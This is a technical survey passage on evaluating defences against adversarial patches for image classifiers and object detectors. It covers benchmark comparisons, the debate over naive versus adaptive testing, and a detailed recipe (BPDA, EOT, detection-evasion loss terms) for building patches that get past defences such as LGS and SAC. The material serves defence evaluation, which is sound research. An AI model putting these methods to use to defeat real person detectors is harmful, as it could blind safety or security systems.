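| NutNet | 72.32 | +38.43 | 80.50 | +7.02 |

SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, almost never found the GNAP patches and changed nothing. Judged by the defended scores alone, SAC would still appear to cope better with GNAP than with AdvPatch.

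Earlier work argued that naturalistic patches get past defences more easily because their fine detail blends into the surroundings at high frequencies. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between naturalistic and conspicuous patches. They then measured the statistical distance between sets of images and found that the conspicuous patches were mostly close to one another, while the naturalistic ones lay further away. They argue that many defences depend on the distribution of patches or clean images they learned from, so an unusual patch gets through.

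The comparison covers only five attacks, but its one exception supports the explanation. Patches made with TC-EGA on YOLOv2 do not look natural, but they were statistically unusual. NAPGuard scored 47.48 against them and 72.87 against T-SEA patches, which are also conspicuous.

A defence can score poorly against patches outside its training data. With its published weights, SAC scored only 4.17 against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch that the main comparison leaves out. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own dataset without any AdvCloak patches, its score rose to 71.29. The same retraining raised NAPGuard from 52.21 to 73.16, but Adyolo, which teaches the detector to recognise patches as a class of object, only rose from 18.29 to 22.36. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older and much smaller dataset, lowered its score to 43.85.

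The best design can also change when the patches are new. *The Unseen Adversaries* compared simple classifiers that flag images containing a patch, using features from either VGG16 or a vision transformer. The VGG16 features worked better for patches the classifier had trained on, and one type of classifier using them had accuracies of at least 99% on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The vision transformer features generalised better to new patches.

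Defences' scores vary most on patterned clothing. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on videos of people wearing adversarial clothes made to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. LGS scored 0.44 against AdvTexture, a repeating pattern with no limit on its colours, and 98.83 against AdvCaT, which has to look like camouflage. SAC scored 60.80 against AdvTexture and 5.94 against AdvCaT. Each score comes from a small sample, 192 frames of six videos, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

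The test images also affect how strong a patch is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) compared everyday photographs with driving scenes, where pedestrians take up less of the picture. For patches made with T-SEA on YOLOv2, with no defence, it reports a mean average precision of 20.71 on everyday photographs and an average of 52.15 over seven driving datasets. The same patch would therefore be an easier test of a defence on driving images.

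### IAP: an attack that avoids what defences look for

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) aimed to make patches that neither people nor defences would detect. Many defences search for conspicuous regions, so a patch that blends in may evade them even if the attacker has never studied them.

The attack first finds a position that matters to the classifier's decision and has enough texture to hide changes. It then optimises the patch with a penalty on visible differences, and adjusts each pixel's three colour values together so that the pixel keeps its basic colour. In a study, 28 participants correctly picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time.

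In the test against the six defences, the attacker knew the weights of the ResNet-50 classifier and could compute its gradients. Dutta and Zhang made the patches in advance on the undefended classifier, without optimising them against any of the defences. Each patch measured 84×84 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 14% of the area. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the image "toaster" after the defence had processed it.

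They compared IAP with the original patch of Brown and colleagues, the patch from *LaVAN*, a generator-based attack called GDPA, and PGD restricted to the patch area. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower values are better for the defence.

| Attack | No defence | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | Digital watermarking | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 99.1 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
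| LaVAN | 100.0 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 93.7 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| PGD in the patch area | 97.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| IAP | 99.5 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

An evaluator who used only the first patch would report that SAC stops about 97% of attacks, but it stops none that use IAP. All five attacks work almost equally well on the undefended classifier, so an evaluator can't use those results to predict how well each attack will work against a defence.

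The PGD row is surprising because its patches beat the patch of Brown and colleagues against all six defences, even though the attacker could change each value inside the patch by at most 16/255. An ordinary patch attacker can also make much larger changes. The PGD patches probably did better because they are much less conspicuous. The larger changes that help a patch fool the model may also make it easier to find.

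These rates count only images classified as "toaster", so they cannot be converted into robust accuracy. SAC's rate was 2.7%, but some of the other 97.3% of images may have been given other wrong labels.

IAP is a naive attack in its procedure, since the defences were used only at evaluation. But Dutta and Zhang designed it with how patch defences typically work in mind, which puts their attacker somewhere between one who ignores defences and one who optimises against a particular defence.

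### The dispute over the value of naive tests

Zhang and colleagues call the non-adaptive attacker, who does not know which defence protects the detector, "weaker but more realistic". This description would fit a person who downloads a patch or wears a ready-made adversarial shirt. Carlini and colleagues also accept that the purpose of a test affects its design. They expect a test of one spam filter against outside attackers to differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

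Zhang and colleagues ran both naive and adaptive tests on their defence, ASD, which blurs regions with unusually strong detail at several scales. Against AdvPatch, ASD scored 83.75 in the naive test and 58.78 under the strongest of three adaptive attacks. When they combined it with a detector trained on L-infinity noise, the scores rose to 93.21 and 88.00. The naive scores alone would greatly understate the benefit of the trained detector, which added about 9 points in the naive test and 29 in the adaptive test.

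Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an unaware attacker is not useful in practice, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. They also point out that many earlier schemes withstand unaware attackers, so passing this test does little to distinguish a new defence from them.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in their 2017 paper only to show that some defences fail even against such a weak attacker, and they now regret not saying so explicitly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) accepts non-adaptive attacks as a sanity check but recommends leaving the results out of a paper's main body.

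This disagreement is partly about how often real attackers know which defence they face, and neither side offers data on that. If most attackers reuse old patches, the naive score is a fair estimate of everyday performance. But the IAP results show that an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can still do far better than the old patches. A benchmark of existing patches gives little indication of how a defence would perform against that attacker.

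An attacker with a copy of a published defence could also try a handful of existing patches and keep the one that works best, without computing any gradients. Against the detector DDETR with SAC, this would lower the score from 46.33, the mean over the benchmark's hiding patches, to 20.62, the minimum. The minimum is therefore more informative than the mean, even about attackers with little skill.

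## Building a white-box attack that takes the defence into account

Most of the work in building an adaptive white-box attack is getting a usable gradient through the defence g, because many defences contain steps, such as thresholds and masks, that have no useful derivative.

It is easy to build an adaptive attack badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks on thirteen published defences. The designers of nearly all of them had already run an adaptive test, yet all thirteen lost much of their claimed robustness to attacks built from well-known tools. The paper concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because the attack has to be adjusted for each defence. The steps below are therefore a checklist whose details depend on the defence.

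### The procedure

1. Write the defended system as one function, F(x) = f(g(x)), and check that it reproduces the defence's published scores.
2. Go through g and mark every step that blocks gradients, such as a threshold, a hard mask, rounding or a long iterative loop.
3. Differentiate through all the other steps exactly.
4. Run each blocking step as it is on the forward pass, and use BPDA to replace it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass.
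5. If the defence draws random numbers, average the gradient over many draws at every optimisation step.
6. If the defence makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a patch is present, add a term to the loss that lowers the quantity behind that decision.
7. Search over positions as well as pixel values, and use F for both searches.
8. Start again from several different patches, run each attempt until it stops improving, and score the results on the real defence.

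The same paper recommends starting with plain gradient descent on the complete defence and adding complications, particularly extra loss terms, only if that fails. A simple attack is easier to debug. Step 6 is for defences where the attack cannot avoid detection using the gradient of F alone.

### Getting a gradient through the defence

Let u = g(x) be the image that the defence passes to the model. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is

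$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\ \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The last factor is the gradient of the undefended model, computed at the processed image. J_g(x) is the Jacobian of the defence, which lists how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel.

Suppose g gives each pixel a suspicion score s_i(x) and blacks out the pixel if the score exceeds a threshold t. A tiny change to the image almost never moves a score across t, so the threshold contributes nothing to the derivative. The attack therefore gets no gradient for masked pixels, because small changes to them don't affect g's output. It does get a gradient for visible pixels, which g leaves unchanged, but nothing in that gradient helps the attack keep their scores below t.

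Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for such cases. The simplest version treats g as the identity function on the backward pass, so that J_g becomes the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the defence, computes the model's gradient at the result and applies that gradient to the original image. This is a reasonable approximation if the defence's output g(x) is close to its input x, as with a denoiser that changes the image only slightly.

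The general version allows any differentiable function that approximates the blocked step. For the mask above, the attacker could use a steep sigmoid of s_i − t, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Its derivative depends on s_i, so the gradient now points towards changes that keep useful pixels below the threshold.

BPDA should use the replacement only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations, because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

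If a defence g runs a long optimisation loop, its gradient can vanish or explode during backpropagation, which makes it useless in practice. Athalye and colleagues avoid this with a change of variables x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then optimise z through f(h(z)) without running the loop. For a patch attack, h must also leave every pixel outside the patch unchanged, or the result falls outside the perturbation set.

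A gradient can also be correct but valid only over a tiny distance. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so very small changes to the image can make the loss jump. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity noise without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image lowered these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

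### Averaging over the defence's randomness

If g draws random numbers r, the attacker wants a patch that works for most draws. A gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that helps only for that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the technique that makes printed patches work at many angles, also applies here. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n draws:

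$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_k}(x)),y)$$

ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its original evaluation used BPDA and several random restarts, but only one random draw of deleted pixels per step. In a reproduction of that attack on CIFAR-10, with noise of 8/255, accuracy fell to 35% for a normally trained model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Averaging over 40 draws at each step reduced it to 15% and 32%. The same architecture scores over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

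When a defence averages a model's outputs, the attack has to compute gradients through that averaging. Mixup Inference, for example, blends each input with other images and averages the model's outputs. The attack in its original evaluation averaged the perturbations from several separate attacks, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. An attack that differentiated through the whole blending and averaging step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

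When a defence is random, an attack can also appear to succeed by chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a classifier so noisy that it got an unmodified image wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An evaluator should therefore score the finished patch on fresh draws of the defence's randomness that were not used to optimise or select the patch.

### A worked example: local gradients smoothing

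LGS is a good example because most of it is differentiable. It first measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel:

$$\|\nabla x\| = \sqrt{(\partial x/\partial a)^2 + (\partial x/\partial b)^2}$$

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It rescales these values so that the flattest point in the image gets g = 0 and the sharpest gets g = 1. It then divides the map into overlapping 15×15 blocks and sets g to 0 in any block whose average is at most 0.1. Finally, it darkens the remaining pixels:

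$$\hat x = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x))$$

*Local Gradients Smoothing* uses λ = 2.3 in its main comparisons and clips λg to the range from 0 to 1. Any pixel with g above 1/2.3 ≈ 0.43 therefore turns black.

In this example, a grey patch pixel has value 0.8 and differs only from one horizontal neighbour. The largest difference anywhere in the image is 1 and the smallest is 0, so g equals the difference between the two pixels. The table shows the result for three patches, each with roughly uniform sharpness.

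| Patch | Neighbour | g | λg after clipping | Output pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply varying | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderately varying | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.432 |
| Smooth | 0.75 | 0.05, set to 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The defence erases the sharp patch and leaves the smooth one untouched. A smooth patch can still hold a strong pattern. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.09, the patch can go from black to white in 12 steps, so a 42-pixel row has room for three complete changes.

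To see how the attack finds such patches, take the moderately varying case. With x_i = 0.8 and x_j = 0.6, the output pixel is

$$\hat x_i = x_i\,\big(1 - 2.3\,(x_i - x_j)\big)$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_i} = 1 - 2.3\,(x_i - x_j) - 2.3\,x_i = -1.30, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_j} = 2.3\,x_i = 1.84$$

Suppose the model's gradient points towards a brighter output pixel. Brightening x_i makes the output darker, because the extra contrast triggers more smoothing. Raising x_i from 0.80 to 0.81, for example, lowers the output from 0.432 to about 0.419. An attack that follows the exact gradient instead darkens x_i and brightens its neighbour. If both reach 0.7, the contrast is gone and the output is 0.7.

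The same happens across the whole patch. Wherever the attack needs a bright pixel to reach the model, the gradient through the smoothing step also reduces the contrast around that pixel, so the attack does not need a separate smoothness penalty.

The identity version of BPDA would set these two derivatives to 1 and 0, giving the wrong sign for x_i and omitting the neighbour's effect.

Clipping still causes a problem because once λg exceeds 1, small changes to the input leave the output at 0, so the exact gradient is also 0. A patch that starts as random noise may contain many such pixels. An attacker can start from a flat grey patch instead, or ignore the clipping on the backward pass. For the sharp patch in the table, the formula without clipping gives derivatives of −1.99 and 1.84, which again push the two pixel values closer together.

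### How Chiang and colleagues broke LGS and digital watermarking

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues showed how much it matters for an attack to take a patch defence into account. They tested LGS and digital watermarking, two defences with good reported results.

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) introduced the digital watermarking defence, which computes a saliency map showing how strongly each pixel influences the predicted class. A patch produces a dense cluster of influential pixels, which are fairly spread out in ordinary images. The defence applies a threshold to the map, closes small gaps, discards small regions and blacks out those that remain.

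Hayes tested the defence on VGG19 with patches covering 2% of the image. It neutralised 98.0% of successful targeted LaVAN attacks that ran until the model was 90% confident in the target class, but only 63.0% of untargeted ones. The untargeted attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so they showed up less clearly in the saliency map.

Hayes also considered an attacker who knows the defence but not its settings. He argued that attacking the defended model directly fails because the defence masks the patch once it becomes salient enough, leaving the attacker with no further information. He therefore scattered the altered pixels to avoid forming a cluster. When he spread 2% of the pixels over 5% of the image, the defence still neutralised 91.2% of the attacks. This share fell to 29.9% when he spread them over a quarter of the image and to 4.6% when he allowed them anywhere. He concluded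 that the defence was sound if the attacker was confined to a small region.

Chiang and colleagues kept to a small region and still broke the defence. They treated the masking as the identity on the backward pass, so masked pixels received a gradient as if they were still visible. This gave the attacker the information that Hayes thought was lost. For LGS, they could not differentiate through the block and threshold steps, but found that differentiating through the smoothing step alone provided enough gradient.

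To keep the comparison fair, they used the models from the earlier work (VGG19 for digital watermarking and Inception v3 for LGS) and first reproduced most of the published results. Both attacks used iterative FGSM, which repeats small FGSM steps. They placed patches only in the corners of the image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Patch size | LGS, naive attack | LGS, adaptive attack | Digital watermarking, naive attack | Digital watermarking, adaptive attack |
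|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78 | 14 | 56 | 13 |
| 52×52 | 75 | 5 | 49 | 8 |
| 60×60 | 71 | 3 | 45 | 5 |

Under the naive attack, LGS looked about 22 points better than digital watermarking at the smallest size, but the two were almost equal under the adaptive attack. LGS can still look good in naive tests, with a mean of 71.58 AP@0.5 in the 2025 benchmark of detector defences.

The naive LGS figures are higher than the 69% to 71% in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, and 78% is also above that paper's 75.61% for the undefended model on clean images. The two groups must have used different test images or procedures, so the drop within each column pair is more reliable than any comparison between the papers.

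Chiang and colleagues then ran the same comparison on small images, but let the attacker place the patch anywhere. These figures are percentages averaged over three models.

| Dataset and patch size | Defence | No defence, under attack | Defended, naive attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | LGS | 80.1 | 90.0 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | LGS | 25.4 | 31.3 | 24.2 |
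| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | Digital watermarking | 25.4 | 43.3 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | LGS | 0.4 | 22.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | Digital watermarking | 0.4 | 59.3 | 15.6 |

In the first three rows, the defended models did worse under the adaptive attack than the undefended models did under the ordinary one. On MNIST, LGS lowered accuracy on clean images by only one point, which doesn't explain the 19-point gap. The smoothing may have given the attacker a new way to change the image, since a patch can make LGS darken pixels. But all these figures are upper bounds, and a better attack on the undefended models might close the gap.

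Digital watermarking still helped somewhat against 5×5 patches, with 15.6% accuracy instead of 0.4%. But its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 45.3%, below the 59.3% it reached under the naive attack. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes something, usually the patch if there is one and part of the object if there is not.

### Why an earlier BPDA test had favoured LGS

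*Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS) already included an adaptive test with BPDA. It attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 42×42 patches on Inception v3, using the same target class, patch position and number of iterations for every defence. The attack succeeded on 88% of images with no defence and 18% with LGS. Against the other image transformations in the comparison, it succeeded on 73.3% with JPEG compression, 75% with median filtering and 83% with a reduced number of colour levels. The paper concluded that LGS was the most resistant of the defences it tested.

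The paper attributes this result to the small size of the patch. A patch attacker controls few pixels, and LGS removes almost all the variation within them, so BPDA has little to optimise. However, Chiang and colleagues used patches of the same size, and their attack left only 14% of images correctly classified.

A more likely explanation is that the test ignored the defence on the backward pass, which amounts to using the identity as a stand-in. That works well for JPEG compression, which returns nearly the same image, but poorly for LGS, which turns a sharp patch black. For LGS, it even gives a gradient with the wrong sign in the worked example. The test may therefore have ranked the defences partly by how closely they resemble the identity.

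The attacker's goal also differed. *Local Gradients Smoothing* counted an attack as successful only if it produced a particular wrong class, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label. This probably explains some of the gap, because the two groups also got different results for digital watermarking, where both used the identity. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports an attack success rate of 25.6%, whereas Chiang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 13%. The models differed too, so we can't tell from these results how much each choice contributed.

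An evaluator can check a stand-in before relying on it by changing a few patch pixels slightly, running the real defence, and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. This check would have exposed the wrong sign for LGS. If a defence uses hard thresholds, the test changes need to be larger, because very small ones rarely cross them.

### Adding a loss term for what the defence detects

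Some defences raise an alarm instead of repairing the image. The attack then has to fool the model without setting off the alarm, but the model's loss alone does not measure whether the alarm goes off.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, tested their own detector in this way. Many detectors look for unusually strong signals inside the network and use one fixed threshold to decide which signals count. An attacker can adapt to a single threshold, so SpaNN applies a whole series of them to the first layer's output. It measures how the clusters of strong signals change from one threshold to the next, and a small network turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The adaptive attack minimises

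$$L_a(p) = (1-\gamma)\,L(p) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{SpaNN}(A(x,p))\big]$$

where L(p) is the usual loss of a patch that hides people from a detector, A pastes the patch onto the image, and γ sets the weight on avoiding detection.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. As γ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches' effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The attack also evaded some defences it was not designed for. Against detectors based on Jedi and on Themis, which also looks for dense areas of strong signals, it lowered detection rates well below those in the defences' own adaptive tests.

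The attacker needs a patch that fools the model and avoids the alarm on the same image. Separate rates for the two do not show how often this happens. If a patch fools the model on 40% of images and avoids the alarm on 50%, it could do both on between 0% and 40% of images. An evaluator should therefore count the images on which the patch does both, and use that count to choose γ.

A loss term can also optimise the wrong quantity. One defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* has a separate detector for each class and uses only the detector for the predicted class. Its designers' attack first fooled the model and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong classes, but that score could come from a detector the defence wasn't using. The replacement attack targeted one wrong class at a time, first in the model and then in the matching detector, and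 kept the best result over all classes. It lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with the defence set to reject 5% of clean images.

An attack can also imitate a clean image. In the same paper, one attack targeted a defence that looks for unusual class scores. It tried to reproduce the scores of a real image from another class. The defence's designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks, but the defence caught only 17% of these. Once the attack also averaged over the defence's random noise, the defence caught none. These attacks could alter every pixel slightly. A patch attacker could use the same objective, but might find it harder to match all the scores from one small region.

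### Objectives for different types of defence

The extra objective depends on what the defence measures. The table covers the main types in the detector benchmark of Zheng and colleagues.

| Type of defence | Examples | What the patch should do besides fooling the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch detector | NAPGuard, Adyolo | Lower the defence's confidence that it sees a patch |
| Patch segmenter | SAC, PAD | Lower the predicted patch probability at each patch pixel, or blend in with the surroundings if the segmenter provides no gradient |
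| Entropy or smoothness filter | Jedi, LGS | Keep the measured quantity in the range of clean images |
| Filter on the model's internal signals | Zmask | Avoid unusually strong signals in the patch region |
| Generative reconstruction | NutNet, DIFFender | Survive the reconstruction, for every draw of its random noise if it uses any |

Zheng and colleagues could compute gradients through NAPGuard and Adyolo, so they added each defence's output to the attack's loss. PAD relies on Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and they could not compute gradients through it. Instead, they required the patch to resemble its surroundings in texture and meaning, because PAD looks for regions that stand out in those respects. This objective is indirect, so a patch could satisfy it and still end up in PAD's mask. For LGS, they added a penalty on rough patches.

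Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five other defences, so differences between defences in their adaptive test may partly reflect how hard each defence's designers tried to break it. PAD held up comparatively well in that test, while SAC was easy to bypass.

Defences that seem similar can need different objectives. LGS reacts to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, while Jedi reacts to entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels in a window spread over the possible values:

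$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

where q_k is the share of pixels with value k. A black-and-white checkerboard has sharp edges everywhere but an entropy of only 1 bit, because it contains just two values. A smooth blend through all 256 grey levels in equal amounts has no sharp edges but the maximum entropy of 8 bits. A smoothness penalty might therefore get a patch past LGS and do little against Jedi, while a limit on the number of colours could do the reverse.

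Entropy also depends on how many pixels have each value, and these counts jump when a pixel changes value. On the backward pass, the attacker can use soft counts, in which each pixel contributes partly to several nearby values. Jedi sets a separate threshold for each image, so the attack has to recompute it as the patch changes.

Against NutNet, the attacker can penalise the difference between the patch and NutNet's reconstruction of it. DIFFender's diffusion model uses many steps and random noise, so an attack on it may need to average over the noise and use an approximation of some steps. If the attacker uses fewer steps to save memory, the final score should still come from the model with all its steps.

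### Position, restarts and convergence

A position that works well against the undefended model may work badly once the defence is on. With LGS, for instance, a patch placed where its edges contrast with the background creates a sharp border that the defence will darken. The position search should therefore run on the defended system. An adaptive version of the IAP attack by Dutta and Zhang would repeat its position search with the defence in place.

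To use less compute than full optimisation at every position, an evaluator can run a short attack at a few dozen positions, keep the handful with the highest loss and run the full attack only there. The short runs need to be long enough for the patch to start getting past the defence, or the search will favour positions that only look promising early on.

Restarts help because gradient search can get stuck. For image-specific patches, an image counts as robust only if every restart fails. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that repeated attempts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more, and criticises the original test of k-Winners-Take-All for using only 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions.

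No fixed number of steps is enough for every defence. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on what each attack needed to converge. Evaluators can check whether an attack is strong enough by doubling the number of steps, then restarts, then random draws, and seeing whether accuracy still falls. The amount of computation is the product of these three numbers, so 1,000 steps with 40 draws and 5 restarts take 200,000 gradient computations per image. If this is too much computation for the whole test set, a thorough attack on a few hundred randomly chosen images is more useful than a weak attack on all of them.

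## Judging whether a failed adaptive attack shows robustness

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak. The evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone, so they have to look for other evidence.

A common reason for missing a successful patch is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradients are misleading or unavailable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels. The gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD leaves the patch as it started. The defence may score very well under this attack even though it barely restricts the attacker, since a patch that uses only those eight levels passes through the rounding unchanged. BPDA would solve this problem, but masking is harder to notice in a defence with many parts.

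### Checks that expose a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks, mostly with norm-bounded noise in mind. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. An evaluator therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one.

Patch size is the easiest thing to vary. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as a freely placed, image-specific patch grows, because a larger patch can reproduce any smaller one. If measured accuracy does rise, the search at the larger size missed patches that would have succeeded. This holds even though many defences locate large patches more easily, because the attacker need not alter the whole area.

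The evaluator should keep enlarging the patch until it covers the entire image. The attacker can then replace the photograph with one of something else, so accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack probably has a bug. The defence's settings must stay the same throughout, since in some defences they depend on the expected patch size. The rule is only a guide for universal patches.

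A plot of the attack's loss against the number of steps also helps. If the attack minimises its loss, the curve should fall at most steps. If the curve jumps around, a smaller step size may help. A curve that is flat from the start suggests that the gradients are zero. More steps should never weaken an attack that keeps the best patch it has found, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes only one.

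If the loss falls steadily but the attack still fails, the attacker is probably minimising the wrong quantity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls such a loss inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect optimiser could minimise it without fooling the system, so more computation will not help.

Gradient-free search is a more direct test for masking. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a good gradient attack should succeed at least as often as a search that uses only scores or labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 300 of 500 images and a random search breaks 200, including 60 that the gradient attack failed to break. Then at least 360 images are breakable, and the gradient attack missed at least a sixth of them. Comparing only the totals would hide these failures, because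 the gradient attack broke more images overall.

Gradient-free attacks can also fail against defences that are not robust. A defence that rounds its scores can stop attacks that rely on small score changes. Label-only attacks avoid this problem, but they use many more queries, and black-box attacks in general can need over 100,000. Randomised defences also defeat many gradient-free attacks, so the failure of such an attack against a randomised defence is weak evidence of robustness.

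The evaluator can first attack a randomised defence with its random numbers fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate changes.

Testing the attack on a system it should defeat also helps. One option is the same system with only the defence removed, in case one of the other changes is blocking the attack. Another is a defence that other researchers have broken, such as local gradients smoothing or digital watermarking for patches.

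### What the adaptive tests of PAD and DIFFender show

Zheng and colleagues found that their adaptive attack easily bypassed SAC but barely affected PAD. DIFFender was less susceptible than NutNet, the other defence that uses a generative model. The researchers conclude that defences are relatively robust if they use complex or random models, or if they look for properties common to all effective patches.

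PAD's segmentation model reportedly makes the attack's gradients difficult to optimise, and the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model reportedly complicates the training of adaptive attacks. Both explanations concern the difficulty of finding a successful patch, which is not a reason to think that such patches are rare. Gradient masking would produce the same results.

The evidence on PAD is especially weak because Zheng and colleagues had no usable gradient through the segmentation model and only required the patch to match its surroundings. Their loss didn't measure what PAD would do with a given patch, so it is inconsistent in the sense above. The requirement also limits which patches the attack can use, so the patches may have been too weak to fool the detector even without PAD. Running them on the undefended detector would show whether they were.

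PAD might also have a weakness that this attack could not reveal. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, several other defences outperformed PAD because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. In a hiding attack, the attacker succeeds if the defence removes the person. A patch that encourages this mistake might be quite conspicuous, whereas this attack searched for inconspicuous patches.

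Gradient-free search would be the natural next test, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 10,000 queries would take about 83 hours. An evaluator could instead train a small differentiable network to imitate PAD's masks, use its gradients to improve the patch, and test the patch on the real PAD. Until someone tries such an attack, we know only that PAD withstood an indirect one.

Zheng and colleagues tested DIFFender by reusing the adaptive attack from the original DIFFender paper on their own partial reconstruction of the defence. Rerunning that attack with the diffusion model's noise fixed would show whether it works at all. Averaging over many draws of the noise might then restore a useful gradient, as it did for ME-Net. Carlini and colleagues caution that even an enormous number of possible draws may not make an attack much harder, because an input that works for a moderate number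 of them often works for the rest.

A small drop under an adaptive attack also doesn't mean that the defense scores well. An adaptive attacker can always reuse existing patches, and the most damaging of these had already left DIFFender and Zmask with very low scores on the detector DDETR.

The argument for Zmask and Jedi is better. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without the strong internal signals or high entropy that these defences look for is a weaker patch. If so, the defences benefit from a real limit on what patches can do, whatever search the attacker uses. The *SpaNN* experiments partly support this argument, since avoiding detection made patches less effective. But the experiments also suggest that Jedi's own adaptive test, which Zheng and colleagues reused, was too weak.

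### When black-box search gives the stronger test

A gradient attack can do worse than black-box search even when nothing masks the gradients. Croce and colleagues tested this on VGG and ResNet, two standard undefended classifiers, by changing 50 pixels anywhere in 224×224 ImageNet images. Their random search, Sparse-RS, made at most 10,000 queries per image and used only the model's scores. PGD₀, a version of PGD adapted to changing a limited number of pixels, had full access to the gradients. The table gives the percentage of 500 images that each model got wrong.

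| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| PGD₀ | Gradients | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4 | 51.8 |

Croce and colleagues attribute the result to the discrete choice of pixels, which suits random search better than small continuous steps. The last row fits their explanation, because PGD₀ did much worse with gradients estimated from queries, so the true gradients were evidently useful. But JSMA-CE, another gradient method, did slightly better with estimated gradients (49.6% on VGG) than with true ones (42.6%).

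If black-box search beats a gradient attack, this therefore proves that the gradient attack was too weak, but not that the model masks gradients. For patches on the same two models, a white-box attack remained stronger than Sparse-RS. However, a patch's position is also a discrete choice, so a white-box patch attack that searches positions poorly could lose to black-box search for the same reason.

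The other experiment tested ABS, a classifier of handwritten digits that fits a generative model to each image. Every prediction takes 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, so computing gradients through the whole process takes too much computation. Its designers had therefore tested it only with black-box attacks. Their strongest attack on 12 pixels produced an error rate of 31%, which Sparse-RS raised to 55%. On a variant called Binary ABS, Sparse-RS raised the error rate from 23% to 51%.

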